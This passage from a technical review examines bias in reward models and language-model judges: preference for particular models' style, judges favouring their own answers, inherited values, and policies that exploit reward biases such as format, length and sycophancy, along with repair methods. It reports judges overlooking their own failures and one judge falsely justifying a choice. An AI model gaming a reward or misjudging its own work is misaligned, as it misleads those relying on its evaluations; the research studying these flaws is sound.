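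These averages ignore the sign of each correlation. They are small, but with this many independent responses, chance alone would produce an average of only about 0.01. Each reward model also had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value with some individual language models. Squaring these figures suggests that resemblance to one model accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks, compared with about 1% for a correlation of 0.1. The relationship remained significant when the researchers used the panel's mean instead of its median, divided by tokens or characters instead of bytes, or changed the models in the panel.

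Rewarding Gemma's style can produce negative correlations for Llama and Qwen, because text that is unusually typical of Gemma is, almost by definition, less typical of the other models. A negative correlation therefore doesn't always mean that the reward model penalises a style.

Subtracting the panel removes general predictability but not quality. A strong model may assign a correct solution a higher probability than a panel of weaker models does, and a good reward model should score that solution highly. The calculation also pools responses to different prompts. If responses to coding prompts tend to get high rewards and Qwen models are unusually good at predicting code, the correlation with Qwen would be positive even if the reward model never scored the more Qwen-like of two answers to the same prompt higher. Computing correlations within each prompt would remove this second problem.

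### What reward models learn from exceptions

Verhoeven and colleagues approached the question through training data. In the experiment with 25 subsets of PRISM, each preference pair was part of the training data for 20 reward models and absent for five. Its counterfactual memorization is

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big],$$

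where $p(y^+ \succ y^-)$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's actual choice. If this averages 0.90 for reward models that trained on the pair and 0.35 for those that did not, the memorization score is 0.55. Such a pair contradicts what the reward models learned from the rest of the data. A pair with averages of 0.90 and 0.88 follows the general pattern and scores only 0.02.

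To find out which pairs needed memorising, the researchers trained a small network to predict these scores from properties of the pair, including length, politeness, signs of flattery and the names of the source models. They estimated how much each property contributed to the predictions. They call the source model the strongest determinant in PRISM, although their discussion ranks it below the gap between the rater's scores for the two answers. A larger reward model from the same family gave similar results.

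Verhoeven and colleagues' other dataset, Community Alignment, has four candidate answers per prompt, all from Llama 3.3 70B, so the source can't serve as a shortcut. Memorization was instead linked to the group of raters that made the choice, especially a second recruitment wave aimed at people with less formal education. This suggests that reward models can pick up various incidental features of how a dataset was made.

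The comparison between the datasets doesn't separate the effect of source from the effect of quality, because using one model for every answer removes differences in ability between models as well as differences in style.

### Controlling for quality with human votes

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, used Arena's ratings to estimate $P(O)$, the share of comparisons that a model $O$ ought to win against a given opponent. They compared this with $\hat{P}(O)$, the average win rate implied by a reward model's scores for the two models' answers. Their measure of disagreement, the mismatch degree, is

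$$\text{MD} = \frac{|\hat{P}(O) - P(O)|}{\max\big(P(O),\, 1 - P(O)\big)}.$$

The largest mismatch occurred when Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model tuned on preference data, was compared with GPT-4o mini. The five reward models tested had mismatch degrees between 0.162 and 0.639, and a Llama-based Skywork model had the highest. If people would choose the Gemma model's answers 40% of the time, a mismatch of 0.639 in its favour means that the reward model's scores imply a win rate of 78%.

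This is the most direct control for quality among these studies, but it is rough. Zhu and colleagues chose the pair of models with the largest mismatch, so the figures don't describe a typical pair. The ratings come from Arena's prompts, while the reward scores come from AlpacaEval, a different set of 805 prompts. Arena's voters also respond to style, so their votes don't measure quality alone. The implied win rate also depends on the reward model's scale. Doubling every score would leave its rankings unchanged but push the win rate for each pair of answers further from 50%.

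The overvalued models had all gone through preference optimisation, which may have trained them to produce text with features that reward models score highly, such as length or headings. Reward models could therefore overvalue this text without recognising its source.

Zhu and colleagues tried to correct the preference by lowering the Gemma model's scores until its win rate matched the expected rate. They then used the adjusted scores to label new preference pairs and trained the reward model on those pairs. The Skywork model's accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions rose from 68.7% to 73.9%, compared with 68.9% after training on unadjusted labels. But the correction did not reliably reduce the reward models' dependence on style, since accuracy on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, fell for three of the five models.

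| Study | Control for quality | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Different reward models rank the same answers | Reward models differ in the errors they notice and the values they favour |
| Fein and colleagues | None, though the panel removes general predictability | Better answers may be relatively more likely under stronger models |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | None within PRISM | Raters and reward models may both favour better models |
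| Zhu and colleagues | Win rates expected from human votes | Voters' own tastes, different prompts and the scale of the scores |

### Values inherited from the base model

Even with a perfect control for quality, a reward model might score its base model's answers higher because both models favour the same values. It would then be rewarding the content of the answers rather than their form.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a possible answer. In an earlier study, a Gemma-based reward model had scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one had scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

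The 2026 study used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. It also used a published list of words that psychologists associate with two kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations.

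The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from different base models with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again and was hard to remove through training.

One-word answers can hardly vary in length, formatting or sentence structure, so these results are good evidence of an inherited preference about content. They don't show how much that preference affects the score of a full answer to a practical question. The study also didn't test whether reward models give higher scores to answers that their base models wrote.

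Inherited values could nevertheless produce some of the correlations that Fein and colleagues attribute to style. Christian and colleagues show that the difference between two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ can itself be written as a reward:

$$r_{1 \to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and $\beta$ sets the scale. The reward is high for responses to which $\pi_2$ gives a higher probability than $\pi_1$ does. The panel-relative measure is also a difference in log probabilities, but with a panel in place of $\pi_1$. If Llama gives "Freedom" a higher probability than the panel does, that answer counts as Llama-like because of its meaning rather than its style.

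### A source-swap test

Researchers could adapt a sharper test from stylometry. They would have several language models express the same content, and would reverse the pairing of source and quality between training and testing, as the fan fiction experiment did with authors and topics.

For each question, researchers would prepare two short lists of facts, one correct and one containing an error. Models A and B would each turn both lists into answers, and people would check that no facts had changed. Suppose a reward model gives $q$ points for correctness and $s$ points for Model A's writing. The correct answer would then score $q+s$ higher than the wrong one when Model A writes the correct answer and Model B the wrong one, and $q-s$ higher when they swap roles. Differences of 1.4 and 0.6 would give $q = 1.0$ and $s = 0.4$. Researchers can run this part of the test on a reward model that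 has already been trained.

Training two new reward models would show where the preference comes from. Both would start from the same base model, but Model A would write every correct answer in one training set and every wrong answer in the other. Write $b$ for the preference for Model A inherited from the base model and $\ell$ for the preference learned from the data. If the data have equally strong effects in both directions, the source bonuses are

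$$s_1 = b + \ell, \qquad s_2 = b - \ell.$$

Bonuses of 0.5 and −0.1 would mean an inherited preference of 0.2 and a learned one of 0.3. Repeating the experiment with other base models would show whether each favours its own relatives. If a preference for a relative's ordinary answers disappeared once every model wrote from the same facts, inherited values or shared mistakes would explain it better than prose style. Adding more source models would let researchers sort the mistakes by source, as the topic confusion task sorts mistakes by topic.

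No published study appears to have run this full test on reward models. RM-Bench takes most of its correct and incorrect answers from GPT-4o, which removes the source as a clue but doesn't measure its effect. The benchmark by Ma and colleagues can't measure that effect either, because one model wrote both answers in each pair. Among judges, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting answers in another style reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

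The closest study also used language models as judges. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five language models described the same products, research papers and films, then chose between each description and one written by a person. Żatuchin estimated how much more often a model chose its own description than expected from the description's general popularity and the model's general tendency to choose machine-written text. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Yet all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Evaluators can therefore share a strong preference for one source without detectably favouring their own text. The experiment did not vary the quality of the content separately from its source, so it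 can't show how that preference would weigh against correctness.

A source-swap test would depend on how well the models kept to the facts. Sun and colleagues could usually identify the original source of a text after it had been paraphrased, so asking Model B to paraphrase Model A's answer would not be enough. Having both models write from a neutral list of facts avoids that problem, but either might still add an example or explain a point more clearly. Human raters should therefore compare the correct versions too. If they also find Model A's version easier to follow, some bonus for its writing is justified.

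## Whether language-model judges favour their own text

Developers often use a language model to judge answers from several models, including itself. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output beyond what the output's quality warrants. The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's, but a judge that writes good answers should pick them often.

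In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, and Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own above 18.8%. The other judges also ranked Opus's answers near the top and Qwen's near the bottom, so these percentages alone don't measure how much each model favours its own text.

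In a Bradley-Terry model, the judge picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\delta$ is how much better that answer is and $b$ is the judge's bias towards it. An unbiased judge whose answers are better by one point picks them $\sigma(1) \approx 73\%$ of the time. A judge with a bias of one point whose answers are no better does the same, so we can't distinguish the two judges by their win rates.

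### The link with self-recognition

An influential early explanation was that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the judge and one by another model or a person. They asked which summary was better and, separately, which the judge had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model was at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

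When two models each chose between their own summaries and the other's, the rates at which they chose their own added up to more than 100%. Quality can't easily explain this, because the rates would have added up to exactly 100% if both models had judged only quality and judged it alike.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. A judge could answer both questions by picking whichever summary seems more familiar, and fine-tuning that strengthened this habit would raise both measures. The study also didn't adjust the preference scores for which summary in a pair was better.

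### Subtracting an independent verdict

*Beyond the Surface* adjusts for quality by having three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, judge the same pairs. Their combined verdict is the "gold judgment". The DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big].$$

In practice, the score is how often the judge picks its own answers minus how often the gold judges pick them. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 52.3% of the time. The gold judges picked them 54.5% of the time, so the score of −2.2 points gives no sign of self-preference. The gold judges are imperfect, since they agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs in a check.

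A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones may also get a high DBG score. Suppose the gold judges prefer a small model's answers to a much stronger model's only 8% of the time. If the small model judges by guessing, it picks its own answers 50% of the time and scores 42 points without favouring itself. *Beyond the Surface* reports a score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Larger models scored much lower, but perhaps only because they guess less.

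### Comparing a judge's mistakes with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for poor judging, the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They begin with questions on which the judge's answer is wrong, or worse than a reference answer, so that voting for it is a mistake. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the reference, and repeat the comparison. Write $s_J(a, o_R)$ for the probability that judge $J$ votes for answer $a$ over the reference $o_R$. Self-preference is then

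$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)\big],$$

where $o_J$ is the judge's own inferior answer and $o_K$ is the other model's. A judge that votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for another model's wrong answers 47% of the time has a self-preference of only three points.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies. Fifty-one percent of the results remained statistically significant, but only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. The table gives some examples.

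| Judge and task | Vote for own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The smallest Qwen model was close to guessing, regardless of who had written the inferior answer. The last row shows a repeat of part of the 2024 experiment on summaries. GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own inferior ones, which is the opposite of self-preference.

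That reversal may be weaker evidence against the 2024 result than it seems. Two summaries can both lose to a reference without being equally bad, and if GPT-4's summaries lost by more, a fair judge would vote for them less often. On questions with one right answer, a judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it still gets the question wrong when judging. Roytburg and colleagues found similar results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer, so shared mistakes are unlikely to explain all of the remaining excess.

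Judges can favour their own output even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges predict whether programs would pass individual tests, then compared the predictions with the real results. On tests that the programs failed, GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass 38.0% of the time for its own programs, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs by unrelated models.

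Some of this gap arises because a strong model's errors are harder to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failures were in programs on which the judges were less than 70% accurate on average, compared with 19% of the failures of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. But when Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by difficulty, GPT-5 was still about 7 to 15 times as likely to miss its own failures in four of the five groups that had an estimate. GPT-5 may miss the same bug when writing a program and again when judging it, which would bias an evaluation even if it could not tell who wrote the code.

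### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

Ansari and colleagues' main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank an answer gets from the seven judges that didn't write it, minus the rank it gets from the judge that did. A positive value means that the judge placed its own answer closer to first than the others did on average. Because the judges rank the same answer, differences in quality between answers cancel, as in Malik and colleagues' comparison of reward models.

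The two rank columns below are calculated from the published win rates and biases.

| Judge | Own answer beats a competitor | Rank from its author | Rank from other judges | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
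| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Ordering the judges by this bias gives a very different result from ordering them by win rate. Opus has the highest win rate but the fourth-largest bias. Its bias had little room to be larger, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average.

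Comparing ranks also keeps a judge's general harshness from hiding a preference for its own answers. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower out of 5 than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It probably scored every answer harshly.

Random guessing can affect this measure too. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would give its own answers an average rank of 4.5, which would look like self-preference if the other judges ranked them seventh and like a bias against its own answers if they ranked them second. Guessing is unlikely to explain the results here, because the two GPT judges show the largest biases, not the Qwen models, whose answers ranked last.

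A more serious limitation is that Answer Rank Bias uses the other judges as the standard. If GPT-5.6 Sol includes a clinically important detail whose value the others miss, it is right to rank its own answer highly, but the measure would still count this as bias. The study has no completed physician ratings to check this against. To test whether their five scoring criteria caused the bias, Ansari and colleagues removed them for 100 questions, and the average bias was about the same (1.26 places).

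### Judges and their relatives

A judge may also favour other models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this without showing any judge its own text. Judges from four families each compared answers from every pair of those families on 194 prompts, in both orders.

One way to measure family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. Like the win rate, this measure mixes bias with quality. Awuni and colleagues instead compare how much support different judges give the same family's answers. The table shows both measures. The last column is calculated from the published support figures.

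| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Difference between judges (points) | Difference between answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |

Qwen and Yi each gave their own family 7.6 points more support than the other judges did. In the last column, Qwen looks very biased and Yi looks neutral because Qwen's answers were better. Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the estimated preference, though the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items.

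When Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, these judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases. The researchers counted each of these cases as a tie, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in those pairs.

Self-preference doesn't appear in every study. Żatuchin's reanalysis found no clear preference for a model's own text. The design had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of five percentage points, but it could easily have missed an effect of two or three points. Żatuchin also summarises *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which tested 20 judges on answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models'. Whether a judge favours itself seems to depend on the model and the task.

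### What labels do

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of labels from that of writing style with a task that involves no generated text. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence.

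Every model chose from the same sentences, so wording can't reveal which model made a selection. But the models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the others' 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, Chae and colleagues estimated self-preference at 0.18 points across all ten judges. The estimate fell to 0.00 when they excluded two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores.

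The result depended on dropping two judges after seeing their scores, which is a reason for caution. A second analysis kept all ten judges and allowed each to have its own degree of self-preference. It also found no significant average effect, but the judges differed considerably, so some may still favour their own text.

Chae and colleagues next took selections that a judge had rated about equally and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "your own selection" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the other label, whether or not it was true. The selection's true source had no detectable effect. Compared with their ratings without labels, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's.

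A similar experiment with research proposals produced a smaller shift, of 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its novelty scores but lowered its feasibility scores.

Labelling texts as written by a person or an AI can make language-model judges less likely to choose the AI's text. In Haverals and Martin's experiment with Queneau's stories, swapping the labels influenced language models even more than people. In a third group, which saw no labels, people chose GPT-4's passages 55.3% of the time and language models chose them 49.4% of the time. Correct labels lowered these shares by 7.5 points for people and 19.6 for language models, while crediting GPT-4's passages to Queneau raised them by 6.2 and 14.7 points.

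In a second experiment, 14 language models each compared Queneau's stories with versions by all 14, including their own. They chose the AI version 39.9% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 65.7% when it was labelled as human-written.

The label even affected judgments about a rule that anyone can check. One of Queneau's stories avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's version uses it nine times. Language models chose GPT-4's version 28.9% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 63.9% of the time when the label credited Queneau. People chose it less often when the label credited Queneau (18.2%, down from 38.7%), though each figure rests on fewer than 40 judgments. GPT-4o mini justified choosing GPT-4's version by claiming that the text avoided the letter throughout.

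### Recognition or shared taste

Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of the medical questions with every answer's author named, which should have increased the bias if judges favoured their own answers because they knew who had written them. The average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with the names shown.

The bias was slightly larger with the names hidden, so hiding them removed none of it. The difference was 0.09 places, about 8% of the bias. Ansari and colleagues conclude that hiding identity addresses very little of the problem, which could be misread as meaning that it removed 8%.

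This fits two explanations that don't require the judge to identify who wrote an answer. A judge may favour wording it finds predictable, or it may apply the same standards when judging as when writing. For example, a model that treats caveats as important will include them in its answers and reward them when judging. Either tendency would also lead a judge to favour text from related models.

The result doesn't rule out self-recognition. A judge may not connect the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, even if it is that model. It may also have recognised its own answers without the names, although two studies that Żatuchin cites found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

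Awuni and colleagues report the most direct evidence for familiarity. On average, judges gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave a token of an unrelated model's answer. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because good answers may also be more predictable.

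Some evidence suggests that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each program. When judges recognised their own programs, they were 1.88 times as likely to overlook a failure in them as in unrelated models' programs. When they did not, the ratio was 0.72. However, a judge might identify a program as its own because the code looks right to it, and overlook the failure for the same reason.

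In *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting both answers in one style reduced Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But this would remove both the familiar wording and the clues a judge needs to recognise its own text, so the drop doesn't show whether the judge's preference came from familiarity or recognition.

Chae and colleagues' label experiment suggests a better test of whether a judge recognises its own work. If it does, the label "this is yours" adds no information, so the label should affect scores for the judge's own work less than scores for other models' work. The two effects were nearly equal, which suggests that the judges did not recognise their selections. The result was the same for the proposals, but another model had first rewritten them all in a uniform style. None of these studies ran the test on ordinary answers with their style intact.

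The table lists what each explanation predicts about a judge's preference for its own answers in three experiments. The predictions are inferences from the explanations, not published results.

| Experiment | Recognition | Familiar style | Shared standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label answers as the judge's own or another model's | Label matters less for the judge's own answers | Label matters equally for all answers | Label matters equally for all answers |
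| Another model writes equally predictable text that the judge doesn't claim as its own | The imitation gets no bonus | The imitation gets the same bonus | A bonus only if the imitation makes the same choices of content |
| Another model rewrites the judge's answer and keeps every point | Bonus shrinks | Bonus shrinks | Bonus remains |

The second experiment separates recognition from familiarity most clearly. Suppose a judge scores its own answers 0.5 points higher than equally good answers by other models. If an imitation that is just as predictable to the judge also gains 0.5 points, recognition isn't needed to explain the preference. If the imitation gains nothing, familiar wording can't be the cause. Human experts would have to confirm that the imitation is as good as the original, since a judge should score a worse answer lower whoever wrote it.

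## What happens when form is removed from a reward and a policy optimises it

A preference for bold type or long answers may barely lower a reward model's accuracy on a test set, but it can change a large share of a policy's answers once the policy trains against that model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed this in *From Lists to Emojis* by planting a format bias in a reward model with biased examples that made up less than 1% of its training data. Best-of-N selection and iterative direct preference optimization (DPO) both exploited the bias. In iterative DPO, the policy keeps writing new answers and the reward model chooses the preference pairs for training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy can usually change its format more easily than it can improve its answers.

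### How optimisation magnifies a bias

Write $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, known as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for an emoji. When two answers are otherwise equal, the one with the emoji has only a $\sigma(0.3) \approx 57\%$ chance of winning. But if emojis are unrelated to the rest of the score, training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of an emoji by $e^{0.3/0.1} = e^{3} \approx 20$. The share of answers with emojis would then rise from, say, 5% in the reference policy to about 51% in the optimised policy.

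Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured such changes in Gemma 2 9B in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained the model with DPO on pairs labelled by GRM, a small reward model. Its answers to a set of test questions became 16% longer and contained 43% more bold markers. With labels from another reward model, FsfairX, answers became 22% longer and contained 26% more bold markers, but exclamation marks became 43% rarer. Some of the extra length may have been useful.

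### Training on counterfactual pairs

One way to repair a reward model is to train it on pairs that separate content from form. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* does this with a method called CROME. A language model lists the qualities that should decide between answers to a prompt, such as accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them, so the original and the rewrite form a pair with a clear winner. Other pairs differ mainly in ways that shouldn't matter, and the reward model learns to treat them as ties.

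According to a survey by Lamparth and colleagues, a Gemma policy trained with CROME's rewards had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 52.4% for one trained with the original rewards. Length-controlled win rates use a regression to adjust for the length of the answers. In best-of-N selection, CROME raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

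Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use one set of answer pairs with similar content and different lengths, and another with similar lengths and different content. Their method raised a small policy's length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%. However, their length-controlled test of the reward model uses only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that had started to penalise length would do well on it.

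### Projecting a direction out of the activations

Fein and colleagues repair a reward model without retraining it. To find out how a model represents hedging, they give it the same answers with and without a hedge and record its internal state $\mathbf{h}$ just before the layer that produces the score. The average state for the hedged answers minus the average for the direct ones, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$. They call this direction a probe, and remove it from every new answer's state:

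$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

The product $\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h}$ measures how far the state points along the hedging direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that to remove. The method corrects several biases at once by making their directions perpendicular to each other and subtracting each one.

If the final layer is linear, with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the score is $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}$ plus a constant. Suppose $\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h}$ is 1 for a hedged answer and −1 for its direct version, and $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p} = -0.8$. Hedging then lowers the score by 1.6 points. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes this penalty, and $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces it to 0.8 points. Changing the weights to $\mathbf{w} - \alpha(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p})\mathbf{p}$ would give the same scores.

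The probes reduced biases involving length and hedging, and reduced bias from the order of the options in three of the five reward models. On RewardBench 2, the length probe lowered the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length from 0.61 to 0.07, although Fein and colleagues had built it from maths answers alone. For the Llama-based Skywork model, which had penalised verbose maths answers, the same method raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31.

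The hedging probe made the reward models' preferences depend on whether they had ranked the answers correctly, rather than making them indifferent to hedging. After the repair, a model still preferred the direct version when it had ranked the correct answer highest, but it now preferred the hedged version when it had ranked the answers wrongly.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any repair, stayed at 70.1% with the hedging probe and fell to 69.3% with the length probe. Fein and colleagues conclude that the repairs do no significant harm, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

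A direction can also carry useful information. In the test with labels of low, medium and high confidence, fully removing the directions lowered the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama-based model, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. For Skywork's Qwen 8B model, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39.

Fein and colleagues could not use this repair to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. They also classify sensitivity to particular models' writing styles as resistant to it, because the signal for style is mixed with content and can vary with the prompt.

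### Correcting neurons and weights

Shinoda and colleagues developed CIRM, which fixes selected neurons at their median values when the reward model scores an answer. To choose the neurons, they ran each reward model on 500 examples and correlated every neuron's activation with five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and the share of words repeated from the prompt. For each feature, they selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. The selected neurons made up less than 2% of the total.

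The aim is to estimate what two answers would score if they didn't differ in these features. That works only if the selected neurons encode those features and little else, which a correlation can't establish.

When GRM labelled the training pairs for a Llama 3 8B policy, CIRM raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. Labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave a win rate of 40.6%. The table compares CIRM's effect on RM-Bench with that of a length regression from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). The regression estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it.

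| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |
| Length regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |

The length regression seems to have turned FsfairX's preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones, since the correct answer has the plainer style only in the hard comparisons. CIRM avoided that problem but changed little. With FsfairX, it did not lower the share of pairs in which the longer answer won (63.2% before and 63.4% after), so the small improvement in policies trained on those labels probably has another cause.

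Liu and colleagues, who built Arena-StyleConflict, correct several attributes by editing the final layer's weights. Their method, BiasReducer, chooses which attributes to correct from the responses and scores in each new dataset, and needs no preference labels. They used RM-Mistral-7B to train two policies before and after the edit, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' answers.

| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Sycophancy | Words |
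|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

Sycophancy fell after the edit. This need not contradict Fein and colleagues, who tested whether reward models accept a user's wrong answer. The judge here rated sycophancy in a policy's ordinary answers, where flattery and excessive validation can also count.

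### Removing one bias can expose another

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, and the reward model adds up their quality, length and expressed confidence.

| Answer | Quality | Length | Confidence | Original reward | Reward without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B has the highest reward at first because it is long. Removing length from the reward puts C first, so the quality of the selected answer falls from 1 to 0. In an audit of only A and B, the change would look like a success, because the reward model used to score B higher and now correctly scores A higher.

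Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The responses of a policy trained on the repaired reward form the policy-induced distribution, which can include high-scoring answers that are rare or absent in the audit distribution.

Developers usually correct a reward for length by estimating how strongly the score depends on length in the audit data, then subtracting that effect. If they measure linear dependence again on the same data, the result is zero by construction. The corrected score may still depend on length in the answers the new policy writes, so a developer who checks only the audit data can easily miss the remaining dependence.

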